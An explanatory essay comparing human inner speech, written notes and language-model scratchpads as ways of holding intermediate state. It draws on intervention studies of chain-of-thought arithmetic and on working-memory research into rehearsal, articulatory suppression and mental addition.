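# Inner speech, scratch paper and model scratchpads as ways of holding state

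## What does it mean for a word or a mark to hold state?

People who work out a sum in their heads often say the numbers silently to themselves, and people with a pencil to hand write down partial answers. Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something that looks similar when they write out a series of steps before answering. One explanation for all of these cases is that the words or marks hold information that the next step needs. Psychologists have tested versions of this explanation on people for half a century. The research on language models is only a few years old, and it is an open question how far the findings about inner speech and written notes apply to these models. Much of the answer depends on what "holding information" means.

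In computer science, the state of a process at a given moment is the information it needs to take its next step correctly. An interim result is a value that the process produces partway through and needs later.

Suppose somebody adds 367 and 258 in the head by the usual school method, starting from the right. Seven and eight make 15, which gives an answer digit of 5 and a carry of 1. Six, five and the carried 1 make 12, so the next answer digit is 2, again with a carry of 1. Three, two and 1 make 6, and the sum is 625. On reaching each column, the person must have the following available:

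| Place reached | Problem digits still to add | Carry coming in | Answer digits so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 6 7 and 2 5 8 | 0 | none | 7 + 8 + 0 = 15 |
| Tens | 3 6 and 2 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 |
| Hundreds | 3 and 2 | 1 | 2 5 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| End | none | 0 | 6 2 5 | say "625" |

Everything in the first four columns of the table is state, but only the carries and the answer digits are interim results, since the problem's digits came from outside. The items also have to last for different lengths of time. A carry is needed for only one column, whereas the 5 must be kept until the end because English speakers say the hundreds first. The place reached is easy to overlook, but someone who loses it and skips the tens will add 3, 2 and 1 straight after the units and get 65, even though every addition is correct.

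Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, puts the rule for a column into symbols. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits in column i, and cᵢ the carry coming in, with c₀ = 0. Then

rᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ
yᵢ = rᵢ mod 10
cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊rᵢ / 10⌋

where yᵢ is the answer digit (the remainder after division by 10) and cᵢ₊₁ is the carry going out (the number of whole tens). The digits 7 and 8 do not appear in the rule for the tens column. All that the units column contributes to the tens is the carry, and 9 + 6 would have contributed exactly the same. State is therefore much less than a history. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, make this point about the text that language models write: a log records what has happened, while state contains what the process needs in order to go on, and many different pasts can lead to the same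 state.

What counts as state also depends on the procedure. A person who adds from the left (500, then 610, then 625) keeps a running total and has no carry to remember. So the claim that a word or mark holds state is incomplete until we say which procedure is running and which of its steps needs the value.

### Where the state can be

In mental arithmetic the state has to fit into working memory, the limited human capacity to keep information available while using it. Baddeley and Hitch measured this limit in *Working Memory* (1974) by asking students to remember letters while judging whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" correctly described a pair of letters. Remembering one or two letters did not reliably slow the judgements. Remembering six, which is close to the most that many people can repeat back, affected performance in a way that depended on the instructions. Students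 told to put recall first took 4.73 seconds per sentence instead of 2.73. Students told to give both tasks equal weight kept most of their speed but recalled only 3.7 of the six letters on average.

A further experiment in the same series separated the effect of remembering from the effect of speaking. Twelve students judged sentences either in silence or while repeating something aloud at four or five words a second. In silence they took 2.79 seconds. Saying "the" over and over raised this to 3.13 seconds and counting to six raised it to 3.22, though neither increase quite reached statistical significance. Repeating six random digits raised it to 4.27 seconds, and most of that slowdown came from having to remember the digits.

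These were reasoning tasks, so their limits do not transfer exactly to sums, but the comparison with the table is suggestive. Someone who has only heard "367 plus 258" must remember six items on reaching the tens column (four problem digits, a carry and an answer digit), as well as their place. If they can see the problem, they only have to remember the carry, the answer digit and their place.

Inner speech is one way to keep such items. In *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, Fernyhough and Borghi define it as silent speech directed to the self, and many psychologists link it to the phonological loop, a proposed short-term store for speech sounds. In *Inner Speech*, Fernyhough (2026) lists focusing attention and boosting working memory as separate benefits. He adds that some people may have no inner speech, though present methods probably cannot identify them. If such people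 exist and can add 367 and 258 in their heads, inner speech is at most one way to hold a carried digit.

An external record is information kept outside the head, on paper or a screen, where a person can look at it again. A small 1 pencilled above the tens column is an example.

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. From all the text so far, its context, the model computes one new token in a single run through its network (a forward pass). The software adds that token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A scratchpad is the text that a model writes in this way before its answer; "chain of thought" and "reasoning tokens" are other names for it. The term comes from Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, who trained models to write out the steps of long addition, with spaces between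 the digits so that each digit was a token of its own. In their layout the sum above becomes:

```
3 6 7 + 2 5 8 , C: 0
3 6 + 2 5 , 5 C: 1
3 + 2 , 2 5 C: 1
, 6 2 5 C: 0
```

Each line corresponds to a row of the table, with the remaining digits before the comma, the answer digits after it and the carry after "C:". The number of digits left shows which place the calculation has reached. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) sets out 128 + 367 the same way. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) includes a shorter format that gives only the new answer digit and the carry for each column. The remaining digits have to be found in the original problem, so the scratchpad holds only part of the state.

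### Repeating, writing and changing the task

"It holds information" can mean at least three things, and the differences matter once one starts drawing analogies.

Repeating an item may keep it in working memory. Unattended information drops out within seconds, and on this account a person who murmurs "five, carry one" renews the items before they are lost, without storing them outside the head. Repetition takes effort and uses the inner voice, so it should become harder as the number of items grows and should fail when something else occupies that voice.

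Writing an item down stores it outside the head. The person doesn't have to keep repeating the pencilled 1, and it will still be there after an interruption. But they must look at it at the right moment and know what it means. A 1 in the margin is a poor record of a carry if nothing shows which column it belongs to, even if the digit is legible.

A notation may also change the steps a task requires, even when the information is the same. Writing 367 and 258 in columns places the 6 directly above the 5, so a person adding them can see which digits to add next. Somebody who hears the same numbers as words has to work out the alignment. The order in which the answer's digits are written may also matter. Dalton found that three versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small language model with openly available training stages, were less accurate when they wrote the units digit first, even though the column method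 produces digits in that order. In the most fully trained version, accuracy was 85.9% with the usual order and 56.9% with the units first. The two conditions used different sums, which may account for some of the gap, but a gap this large suggests that a notation can suit the procedure on paper without suiting the system that uses it. Olmo had presumably seen far more numbers written in the usual order.

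### Time, computation and attention

A word can help with the next step without holding any state, simply by giving more time. While saying "carry the one", a person may finish recalling that six and five make 11. A language model gets more computation, since every extra token brings another run through the network, whatever the token is. Nye and colleagues listed the two benefits of a scratchpad separately. It lets a model process a problem for longer, and it lets the model store intermediate state and refer back to it.

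In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested whether longer reasoning helps simply by giving a model more computation. They sampled many solutions to the same question from each of 25 models, then paired a short solution with one that followed the same plan but was at least 50% longer. If computation alone explained the benefit, the longer solutions should have been right more often. Among 13 independently trained reasoning models, on a set of mathematics problems, the longer ones were right half a percentage point less often. Length did help some other models, notably a family distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the gain was associated with passages that checked the work. This is good evidence against a pure computation account for most of the reasoning models, but it provides little information about which passages hold state.

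A word might also direct attention. "Now the tens" contains no carry and no answer digit, yet it may stop a person from skipping a column. Dalton's models wrote many lines of this kind ("Step 2: Add the tens place") next to lines that contain interim results ("Write down 0, carry over 1"). Directing attention and holding state can overlap, because the place reached is itself part of the state and a heading that names the tens column records it. The distinction is clearer for values such as the carry, because a token that holds the carry supplies the value instead of sending the solver to information available elsewhere.

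The way to tell these possibilities apart is to interfere with the token and see whether the next step goes wrong in the way that its content predicts. Take the carried 1 that enters the tens column of 367 + 258:

| What the "1" does | Remove it | Replace it with a meaningless mark | Change it to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the carry | 615, unless the solver works out 7 + 8 again | the same | 635 |
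| Gives time or computation | more errors, in no particular digit | little or no change | 625 |
| Directs attention | a forgotten carry (615) or a skipped step | depends on whether the mark still works as a cue | 625 |

Removing the carried 1 is a weaker test than changing it to a 2. If the 1 is removed, a solver who loses the carry and a solver who loses only a reminder to carry will both answer 615, which is a common mistake anyway. Two digits and a carry can never add up to 20, so a correct carry is never 2, and an answer of 635 is hard to explain unless the solver read the 2 and added it.

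Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this kind of test on a small model trained to multiply with written steps. In 8493 × 7, the units give 21, so the carry is 2. They changed the 2 to a 4. The tens column should then come to 63 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model duly wrote 59471 instead of the correct 59451. But a carry token does not always hold state. In another case, where the multiplier's digit was 1, a false carry altered the next digit but not the product, apparently because the model had copied the number being multiplied without using its written steps.

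Another weakness of removal is that the missing value may be recoverable. Dalton had the most fully trained Olmo continue partly written solutions to 51 four-digit sums while he blocked its access to chosen statements. Blocking the statement that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random one, possibly because the statement just before it also gave the carry. Blocking both lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair lowered it to 78.6%. But digits in other columns changed too, so the loss of the carry cannot be the whole cause. When Dalton tried to swap carries inside the network, he used the stricter standard, counting a changed answer as a success only if it was the answer that the swapped carry should produce.

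Tests that alter visible text are hardest to apply when the text has no content to alter. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, between a question and its answer. With the filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on chains of equations in which each value depends on an earlier one. The network's internal activity at the positions of the dots contained the intermediate values. When Brauer and colleagues transplanted that activity from one problem into another, the answer changed in about 35% of cases. It became the other problem's answer in only 6.4%, although that answer rose from roughly 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible outputs. The extra computation that the dots allow can therefore leave behind a value that later steps use, even though a reader can't find that value in the dots.

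## Does repeating words silently keep them in memory?

Silently repeating a short list may help people remember it, but the evidence is less direct than one would expect. People can only repeat what they still remember, so someone who rehearses a list well and then recalls it well may simply have had a good memory of it from the start. Researchers have long assumed that repetition helps, and they have had a mechanism to explain this since the 1970s.

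### The phonological loop

Silent repetition keeps words in memory through the phonological loop, a concept that developed out of Baddeley and Hitch's model of working memory. The loop consists of a store for speech sounds and a process of articulation, usually silent, that renews them. Each sound leaves a trace that fades within about two seconds. Repeating the item before then restores the trace to full strength, and it starts to fade again. Heard words enter the store directly, but a reader must first turn written words into speech sounds, normally by pronouncing them silently.

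This puts a limit on the length of the list. Suppose that each item takes d seconds to say and that the person goes through n items in order, again and again. They return to each item after n × d seconds. If a trace lasts for T seconds, every item survives provided that

n × d ≤ T, and therefore n ≤ T × (1/d)

Here 1/d is the speaking rate in items per second. With T at two seconds, the longest list the loop can hold is twice the speaking rate. Five digits at 0.3 seconds each take 1.5 seconds to repeat, so the person gets back to each digit before its trace fades. Six digits take 1.8 seconds, which is still just short enough. Seven take 2.1 seconds, so each digit has faded by the time the person gets back to it. At half a second per item, the limit is four items.

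Real spans fit the rule reasonably well. On average, people can repeat back about seven digits, six letters or five words, according to figures cited in *Simple Spans Underestimate Verbal Working Memory Capacity* (Barrouillet, Gorin and Camos, 2020). For the rule to hold, a digit would have to take about 0.29 seconds to say, a letter 0.33 and a word 0.4. These times are within the 0.25 to 0.5 seconds per item that researchers usually give for rehearsal.

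### Word length, similar sounds and suppression

The two-second figure comes from *Word Length and the Structure of Short-Term Memory* (Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan, 1975), which found that the number of words a person could read in about two seconds predicted how many that person would recall. Across a wide range of materials, people recalled fewer words when the words were longer. Long words have more syllables and speech sounds as well as taking longer to say, so the researchers also compared words that had equal numbers of both but took different times to say, and found that people recalled the quicker words better.

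Differences between languages also seem to fit this explanation. *Word-length effects in immediate memory* reports that Ellis and Hennelly (1980) suggested Welsh speakers' memory span for digits might be apparently different because Welsh digits take longer to say.

The word-length effect has other possible explanations. Long words also take longer to say during recall, so the last items on the list have more time to fade even without rehearsal. Short words also tend to have more "neighbours", words spelled almost the same way. *No Evidence That Articulatory Rehearsal Improves Complex Span Performance* (Souza and Oberauer, 2020) cites later experiments in which the number of neighbours accounted for the word-length effect found in earlier studies.

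People also make more mistakes when the items sound alike. B, D, P and T are harder to recall in order than F, K, R and Q, even when people only see the letters. The loop explains this because a store of speech sounds would hold B and P in nearly the same form.

Psychologists have used articulatory suppression to test the loop's two parts separately. The participant says something irrelevant over and over, such as "the, the, the", and so cannot use the same articulation to rehearse. If word length matters because long words take longer to rehearse, it should stop mattering. Similar sounds should stop mattering for written items, which no longer get into the store, but heard items still enter directly and should go on being hard to tell apart. The account therefore makes a fairly intricate set of predictions:

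| Source of difficulty | How the items arrive | Effect in silence | Effect under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long words | Seen | Yes | No |
| Long words | Heard | Yes | No |
| Similar sounds | Seen | Yes | No |
| Similar sounds | Heard | Yes | Yes |

The predictions about similar sounds have held up well. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the method, cites Baddeley, Lewis and Vallar (1984) among the studies in which suppression typically removed the effect of similar sounds for written lists, though the effect often persisted for spoken ones.

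Longoni, Richardson and Aiello (1993) tested the effects of word length and similarity of sound on memory for spoken words. Averaged over the different kinds of list, their silent participants recalled 74.7% of lists of short words and 52.5% of lists of long ones. Under suppression the figures were 38.5% and 32.5%, so the gap shrank from 22 points to 6. The gap between similar-sounding and different-sounding lists hardly changed, going from 33 points in silence to 30 under suppression. These results are close to what the loop model predicts, and they would be odd if suppression were only a general distraction.

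But Couture, Veilleux and colleagues (2024) did not get the same result when they repeated the experiment with 30 French speakers in *Articulatory rehearsal and phonological storage in working memory*. The word-length gap was about nine points whether participants kept silent or whispered numbers, and suppression itself had no reliable effect. This is weak evidence against the loop, because participants recalled around 80% of the lists, which left little room for any effect to show. The suppression group also whispered only one number a second, so they may have had time to rehearse between numbers.

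When suppression harms performance, it isn't always clear why, partly because the task varies so much between studies. De Livio and colleagues examined 147 studies from the past decade and found that participants had repeated syllables, words or numbers aloud, in a whisper or silently, at their own pace or an imposed one. Experimenters cannot check whether somebody is silently repeating "la". Repeating a three-digit number also takes up more working memory than repeating a single syllable, as Baddeley and Hitch's experiment with random digits suggests.

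### Remembering the list in order to rehearse it

The effects of word length and similar sounds on recall may show that people hold lists partly as speech, but not that repeating the words preserves the list. In *Rehearsal in Serial Recall* (2015), Lewandowsky and Oberauer argued that repetition mostly does not preserve it. They called rehearsal an "unworkable solution" to decay, a problem they thought did not exist.

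*Does articulatory rehearsal help immediate serial recall?* (Souza and Oberauer, 2018) summarises Lewandowsky and Oberauer's argument, which starts from the fact that people have to retrieve a list in the right order before they can rehearse it in that order. Someone who is trying to hold 5 2 9 4 and begins to lose track of the middle might say "5 9 2 4", which strengthens the wrong order and makes them more likely to repeat it. The first items also tend to get the most rehearsals, because they are available for longest. In Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulations, these items sometimes became so strong that they got in the way of the later ones. Rehearsal brought little or no overall benefit in a simulated memory whose contents decay, and essentially none in one whose contents interfere with each other but do not fade, since there was nothing to renew.

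Simulations can only show that rehearsal might fail in this way. Lewandowsky and Oberauer also objected to the suppression experiments. Saying "the, the, the" stops a person from rehearsing, but it also puts more speech into memory, which may interfere with the list. If the damage came from decay, longer suppression should cause more forgetting. Several studies have found that it doesn't, unless the irrelevant words keep changing.

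When people rehearse a list aloud, those who repeat longer runs of it in the correct order also recall more of it, with a correlation of about 0.46 across the studies that Souza and Oberauer pooled. This doesn't show that rehearsal improves recall, because someone who remembers the list well can do both.

Souza and Oberauer therefore set out to change how much people rehearsed. In Experiments 1a and 1b, with 24 students in each, participants saw lists of six German words, one every five seconds, and did any rehearsing aloud. For some lists they could rehearse as they liked, while for others they had to repeat all the words so far, from the beginning, after each new word, which psychologists call cumulative rehearsal. Participants spoke their answers in Experiment 1a and typed them in 1b.

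With the instruction, participants rehearsed 31.3 words per list instead of 21.9 in Experiment 1a, and 30.0 instead of 19.2 in Experiment 1b. The longest run they repeated correctly also grew, from 3.5 words to 4.4 and from 2.7 to 3.9. But they did not recall more words in the correct positions. The Bayes factors for a benefit were 0.14 and 0.10, which means the results were about seven and ten times more likely if the extra rehearsal didn't help than if it helped. When participants typed their answers, the instruction made them better at recalling the first words on the list and worse at recalling the last ones.

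In Experiment 2, another 24 students more than doubled their rehearsal under the same instruction, from 17.6 words per list to 36.2, and recalled the lists less well. Repeating only the latest word did not improve recall either.

One objection is that people already rehearse about as much as is useful, so making them rehearse more can only interfere. Souza and Oberauer replied that, if so, rehearsing little is not what makes some people's recall worse, and the correlation between rehearsal and recall must have another cause. They also checked whether extra rehearsal helped some participants and hurt others, but those who normally rehearsed least gained no more from the instruction to rehearse than anyone else.

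Experiment 3 addressed the objection more directly by comparing rehearsal with suppression. Twenty-four new students read aloud from the screen in the gaps between the words they had to remember. For some lists they read "babibu" six times, and for others they read the rehearsals that a participant in Experiment 1b had freely chosen for the same list. They were no better at recalling the words in order when they read the rehearsals (the Bayes factor for a benefit was 0.09), though they should have been if natural rehearsal were good for memory.

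When Souza and Oberauer ignored position and counted any word from the list, however, participants recalled more words after reading rehearsals than after reading "babibu". They recalled 77% of the concrete words rather than 66%, and 58% of the abstract words rather than 45%. So rehearsal seems to have helped people remember which words they had seen, though they tended to put the additional words in the wrong positions. Someone doing a sum in their head needs to remember the order too, or they may turn 625 into 652.

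Participants read the rehearsals off the screen, so they didn't have to remember the list to rehearse it. Souza and Oberauer regarded this as an advantage, because poor memory could no longer hide a benefit of rehearsal. But it is also a weakness, and one that is hard to avoid, because the experiment tested the effect of repeating words without the effort of recalling them. If that effort is part of what makes rehearsal work, the experiment would have missed its contribution.

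The choice of words may matter as well. People recalled concrete words better than abstract ones, and in Experiment 1 the slower presentation helped more with concrete words. Souza and Oberauer took this as tentative evidence that people had used the gaps to form images or connect the words. Random letters and digits are much harder to picture or connect, and memory for them probably depends more on sound. Souza and Oberauer use this difference to explain why repeating "babibu" impaired memory less in their experiment than suppression had in earlier experiments with consonants. Their results therefore apply better to remembering a shopping list than to remembering carried digits in arithmetic.

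Mental arithmetic also differs from these experiments because people have to do something else while they remember. Psychologists imitate this with complex span tasks, which put a distracting task between items. Souza and Oberauer (2020) asked students to remember six words and, between words, to judge whether a line would fit into the space between two squares. People rehearsed less than when the gaps were empty, and again those who rehearsed longer runs recalled more. But a group trained to rehearse cumulatively rehearsed much more than untrained participants and remembered no more. Oberauer's 2019 review, *Is Rehearsal an Effective Maintenance Strategy for Working Memory?*, found that experiments manipulating articulatory rehearsal had produced benefits in children but not in adults.

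### Saying "ba" more often

Psychologists in Geneva and Fribourg have defended the role of rehearsal with experiments that avoid some of these problems. In *Working memory still needs verbal rehearsal*, Lucidi, Langerock and colleagues (2015) varied the amount of suppression but kept the spoken syllable the same. They showed 24 students lists of consonants, with a four-second gap after each consonant. During the gap, the students read the syllable "ba" aloud once, three times or six times. Their average spans were 5.75, 5.23 and 5.06 letters respectively.

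These results are hard to explain if suppression harms memory only by adding material. In the interference model that Lucidi and colleagues tested, a distractor does most of its harm when it is new, and repeating the same syllable does almost no further harm. The model could reproduce the results only if each "ba" occupied the person's attention for about a quarter of a second, roughly as long as it takes to commit a new item to working memory. That seems a long time for a syllable that participants had already said hundreds of times.

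If saying "ba" did take up that much attention, it should also have made it harder to remember things that people don't rehearse in words. In a second experiment, 27 students remembered letters and 28 remembered the positions of squares on a screen. They then waited 12 seconds while saying "ba" once, six times or 12 times. The span for letters fell from 5.44 to 5.22 and then 4.96. The span for positions was 3.82, 3.88 and 4.02, so more repetitions did not reduce it. The studies in which longer suppression with an unchanging syllable caused no extra forgetting would be hard to explain if every "ba" did fresh damage only to memory for speech sounds.

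Those studies are a problem for decay too. Lucidi and colleagues work with a theory in which people can also keep items available without saying them, through attentional refreshing. A person strengthens an item, whether a word or a position on a screen, by briefly turning their attention to it. This takes an estimated 50 milliseconds or so per item, several times faster than inner speech. If refreshing can continue while inner speech is blocked, suppression should reduce memory without destroying it, and a longer wait need not make memory worse. Adding this second mechanism makes the theory harder to refute, because its supporters can always cite attention when stopping rehearsal turns out to do little harm.

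Still, separate evidence supports the distinction. Barrouillet and colleagues describe an experiment by Vergauwe, Camos and Barrouillet (2014) in which people remembered letters while deciding whether numbers were odd or even. When they had to say irrelevant syllables at the same time, every letter in memory slowed their decisions. Without the syllables, they could hold up to four letters with no slowing. Rehearsal had apparently kept those letters available without much help from attention. Some patients with damage to Broca's area, a brain region involved in producing speech, also have trouble remembering by rehearsal but not without it, while some with damage further forward have the opposite difficulty.

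### Rehearsing only the first few letters

If rehearsal can hold about four letters and attention another four, people should be able to remember eight, but the normal span for letters is about six. Barrouillet and colleagues suspected that people waste some of their capacity by trying to rehearse the whole list. They devised instructions, called the maxispan procedure, to prevent this.

Participants received a letter every two seconds. The first three, four or five letters were marked in blue and the rest in black. The participants rehearsed the blue letters aloud from the beginning and kept going round them until the list ended, while they tried to remember the black letters without saying them. Then they recalled the blue letters followed by the black ones. In each of three experiments, 20 students followed these instructions and another 20 received the same lists with no advice about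 how to remember them. The table gives the average of each person's best span:

| How the letters arrived | Ordinary instructions | Maxispan |
|---|---|---|
| All seen | 6.10 | 7.30 |
| All heard | 5.82 | 6.52 |
| Blue letters heard, black letters seen | 6.37 | 7.73 |

As Barrouillet and colleagues had predicted, the improvement was largest when participants heard the letters they were going to rehearse and saw the others. Half the maxispan group in that experiment had a span of eight or more.

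The blue letters are good evidence that rehearsal stores letters, rather than only leaving attention free for others. When all the letters were visible, people who rehearsed the blue ones recalled 95% of them in the right position, compared with 80% under ordinary instructions. The number of black letters that followed made no difference, whereas under ordinary instructions each additional black letter made the blue ones harder to recall. The result is a little trivial, since a person who has been repeating "F K R Q" right up to the end only has to repeat it once more. But holding state by repetition would mean just this, that the letters stay available because the person keeps producing them.

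Rehearsal can't have renewed the black letters, because participants were already saying something else when these letters appeared. Yet participants recalled 63% of them, compared with 48% under ordinary instructions, most likely because they no longer needed attention to maintain the blue letters as well. Recall of the black letters stayed at 67% when participants went from rehearsing three blue letters to four, but dropped to 54% with a fifth. This drop is expected if four letters fill the loop and participants need attention to maintain the fifth.

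The procedure seems to show that rehearsal can hold a few letters more or less by itself, and that this frees attention. The effect of an extra letter therefore depends on where it goes. With three blue and four black letters, participants recalled 5.32 letters on average. Adding a fourth blue letter raised this to 6.43, but adding a fifth black letter instead lowered it slightly, to 5.15. If all the letters shared a single store, it is hard to see why the colour of the extra one should matter so much.

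The maxispan instructions might have helped mainly by stopping people from trying to rehearse too much of the list and muddling it. Barrouillet and colleagues would agree that this muddling hurt the people with ordinary instructions. The experiments had no third group who repeated an irrelevant syllable throughout and relied on attention for every letter, which would have helped to measure what rehearsal itself contributes. But avoiding bad rehearsal is unlikely to be enough to reach seven or eight letters, because the people in Vergauwe and colleagues' experiment who had to talk while remembering could hold only about four.

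Alternatively, the colours may have encouraged people to divide the list into two groups, which is known to improve recall. When people group a list, they usually remember the beginning and end of each group best, and they tend to swap items that have the same position in different groups, such as the second letter of each. Barrouillet and colleagues found neither pattern. Such swaps made up 3% of order errors in the maxispan groups and 6% in the others.

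Follow-up studies have mostly looked at what happens when the loop is overloaded. In *The maxispan procedure makes the phonological similarity effect disappear* (2024), Gorin, Camos and Barrouillet reasoned that similar-sounding letters should cause no trouble if people rehearse only three or four of them. A loop that isn't full can maintain even similar letters perfectly, and the remaining letters never enter it. But if people try to rehearse too many, some letters should end up in the system that depends on attention, where similar sounds are easy to confuse. Two experiments supported this. In the original theory, trouble with similar sounds was a sign that the loop was in use, but here the trouble disappears when people use the loop well.

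Labaronne and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between maintenance systems in verbal working memory*, filled the rehearsal loop in another way, with longer words. In five experiments, participants remembered words or made-up words of either one or three syllables. The maxispan instructions again improved recall of both the rehearsed items and the later, unrehearsed ones. But when the rehearsed items had more syllables, people remembered the later items less well, and the advantage over ordinary instructions nearly disappeared. This would happen if the rehearsal loop had limited time and attention had to hold the words that didn't fit. The effect is much harder to explain by differences in spelling or in how long a word takes to say at recall.

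These findings make the dispute with Souza and Oberauer look smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Souza and Oberauer told people to add each new word to the ones they were already repeating, until they were rehearsing all six, while people following the maxispan procedure are told to stop at three, four or five. Jarrold had already suggested that rehearsal might help only within a person's capacity. Souza and Oberauer answered that their instruction had led people to repeat longer runs of words correctly, so participants had been working within their capacity and should have benefited. But even if someone repeats four words correctly, rehearsal can still harm recall if they go on struggling with the fifth and sixth. That would also explain why the participants who typed their answers got better at the beginning of the list and worse at the end.

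Ordinary rehearsal may therefore help adults little with a list of six words, even though rehearsing only a few letters from a list helps a great deal. Someone holding a carry and two answer digits is well within the limit. The main uncertainty is the difference in materials, since the maxispan experiments use letters, which give people fewer ways to remember them than real words do. The evidence would also be stronger if the procedure worked for researchers who doubt the theory.

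### People with little inner speech

In both sets of experiments, people rehearsed aloud so that the experimenters could tell what they were doing. Silent rehearsal may be different. Some researchers have suggested that it is faster and that its words can overlap in time. De Livio and colleagues describe one view in which inner speech fully simulates speaking, and another in which it leaves out articulation and keeps only the earlier stages of preparing to speak. If people can silently abbreviate words, the calculation based on speaking rates is only approximate. However, Tan and Ward (2008) found that people recalled lists about equally well whether they rehearsed aloud or stayed silent.

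Not everyone rehearses, and those who do don't rehearse all the time. When studies ask people how they remembered a list, people report rehearsal on about a third to a half of trials. When Souza and Oberauer presented words at the usual rate of one per second, their participants said nothing aloud in about half of the gaps. The next most common strategy people report is elaboration, such as forming a mental picture that links the words. Those who report elaboration tend to recall more than those who report rehearsal.

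Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared adults who reported little inner speech with adults who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech did worse on a test of memory for words and found it harder to judge whether words rhymed, but they were no worse at switching between tasks. The memory result fits the idea that inner speech helps keep words available. But as with the correlation between rehearsal and recall, there could be another explanation, because people with poor memory for speech sounds might both remember fewer words and have less inner speech. One test would be to have both groups repeat the first three or four items aloud, which should shrink the difference if people with little inner speech remember less because they don't rehearse.

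## Which parts of mental arithmetic depend on the inner voice?

People doing sums in their heads seem to need the inner voice mainly to remember digits they can no longer see. They need it much less to recall that 7 and 8 make 15, and remembering to carry depends more on attention than on speech. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people add while saying something irrelevant. But two patients with very small digit spans could still add, so using the inner voice can't be the only way to add.

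### Digits that have to wait

Hitch (1978) showed that forgetting causes some of the mistakes in mental arithmetic. People forgot an interim result more often when there were more stages of calculation between working it out and using it, and they made fewer errors when they had a written record of the problem. Imbo, De Rammelaere and Vandierendonck (2005), in *New insights in the role of working memory*, review later research on carrying. They explain that, on Hitch's account, people have to store a carry in one step and retrieve it in a later one, and get the sum wrong if they forget it in between.

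A written record helps because it leaves fewer digits to hold in memory. Someone who has only heard 367 + 258 has to hold four digits while adding the units and two while adding the tens. That makes six, counting each digit once for every column it is held through. Saving the answer for the end adds three more, because the 5 is held through two columns and the 2 through one. The carry adds nothing to the count because it is used immediately in the next column.

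| | Numbers only heard | Numbers visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answer given at the end, hundreds first | 9 waits | 3 waits |
| Answer written column by column, units first | 6 waits | No waits |

If people had a 3% risk of forgetting the digit during each wait, they would get about 24% of these sums wrong in the worst case, 17% if they could write the answer as they went, and 9% if they could see the numbers but had to save the answer for the end. Real forgetting is unlikely to be so regular, but the number of waits is still a useful guide to how much an experiment requires people to remember.

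Children can also manage larger sums when the numbers stay in view. Adams and Hitch (1997), in *Working memory and children's mental addition*, found this in English- and German-speaking children aged seven to eleven. The children presumably knew the same arithmetic in both conditions, so memory must have limited them when the numbers were out of sight.

These results don't identify the kind of memory involved. Logie, Gilhooly and Wynn (1994) tried to find out by giving people a second task while they added up a series of two-digit numbers. *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory* (Furst and Hitch, 2000) reports that, in that study, generating random letters disrupted addition most and articulatory suppression had a smaller effect. Spatial tapping disrupted addition slightly, and only when people saw the numbers instead of hearing them. The wrong answers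 tended to be close to the right ones, which suggests that people had lost a digit or a carry rather than the whole calculation.

Random letters are speech too, so the people producing them could not easily rehearse either. But they also had to choose each letter and avoid patterns. Psychologists usually attribute the extra disruption to a load on the central executive, the part of Baddeley and Hitch's model that directs attention and controls the stores. Logie and colleagues found that the second tasks disrupted sums with several carries no more than sums with one, and they suggested that keeping track of carries puts little load on working memory. But they did not test sums without a carry, and their experiment could not separate remembering the problem from working it out.

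### Four seconds to read the sum

Furst and Hitch separated the two by varying how long people could see the problem. They showed 30 students pairs of three-digit numbers in columns on a screen. For 18 of the students, the numbers disappeared after four seconds, about as long as it takes to read them aloud. For the other 12, they stayed until the student had finished. The students wrote the answer starting with the units digit and could not make notes or use their fingers.

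Each student did some of the sums in silence, some while saying "the" once a second and some while reciting the alphabet from a randomly chosen letter. These are the percentages of sums they got wrong:

| While adding | Numbers shown for four seconds | Numbers visible throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Saying "the" | 32.4 | 9.3 |
| Reciting the alphabet | 31.7 | 10.2 |

Saying "the" doubled the errors when the numbers disappeared but made no difference when they stayed visible. If it had interfered with recalling number facts, or just distracted people, it should have increased errors in both cases. Furst and Hitch concluded that people use the phonological loop when they have to remember the problem, but not to retrieve facts such as 7 + 8 = 15. They had expected reciting the alphabet to be more disruptive than saying "the", because people have to keep track of their place.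 But it was too easy, so it served as a second form of suppression.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The conclusion depends on suppression affecting the two groups differently, and the test of that difference fell short of significance (p < 0.10). When Furst and Hitch combined the two speaking tasks and tested each group separately, the effect was significant with the brief display (p < 0.001) but not with the continuous one. A significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. The continuous-display group was also small. Each student did nine scored sums per condition, so 10.2% and 9.3% are 11 and 10 wrong answers out of 108. The study could easily have missed an increase in errors of a few percentage points.

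The brief display may also have hidden some of the students' reliance on the loop. Correct answers took about five and a half seconds on average, including writing, so the numbers had usually been gone for only a second and a half when the students finished. Furst and Hitch point out that faster students could do part of the sum while it was still on the screen. This may be why the students made very few errors on sums without a carry, even while talking. On sums with two carries, their error rate rose from 26% in silence to more than 50% with either speaking task.

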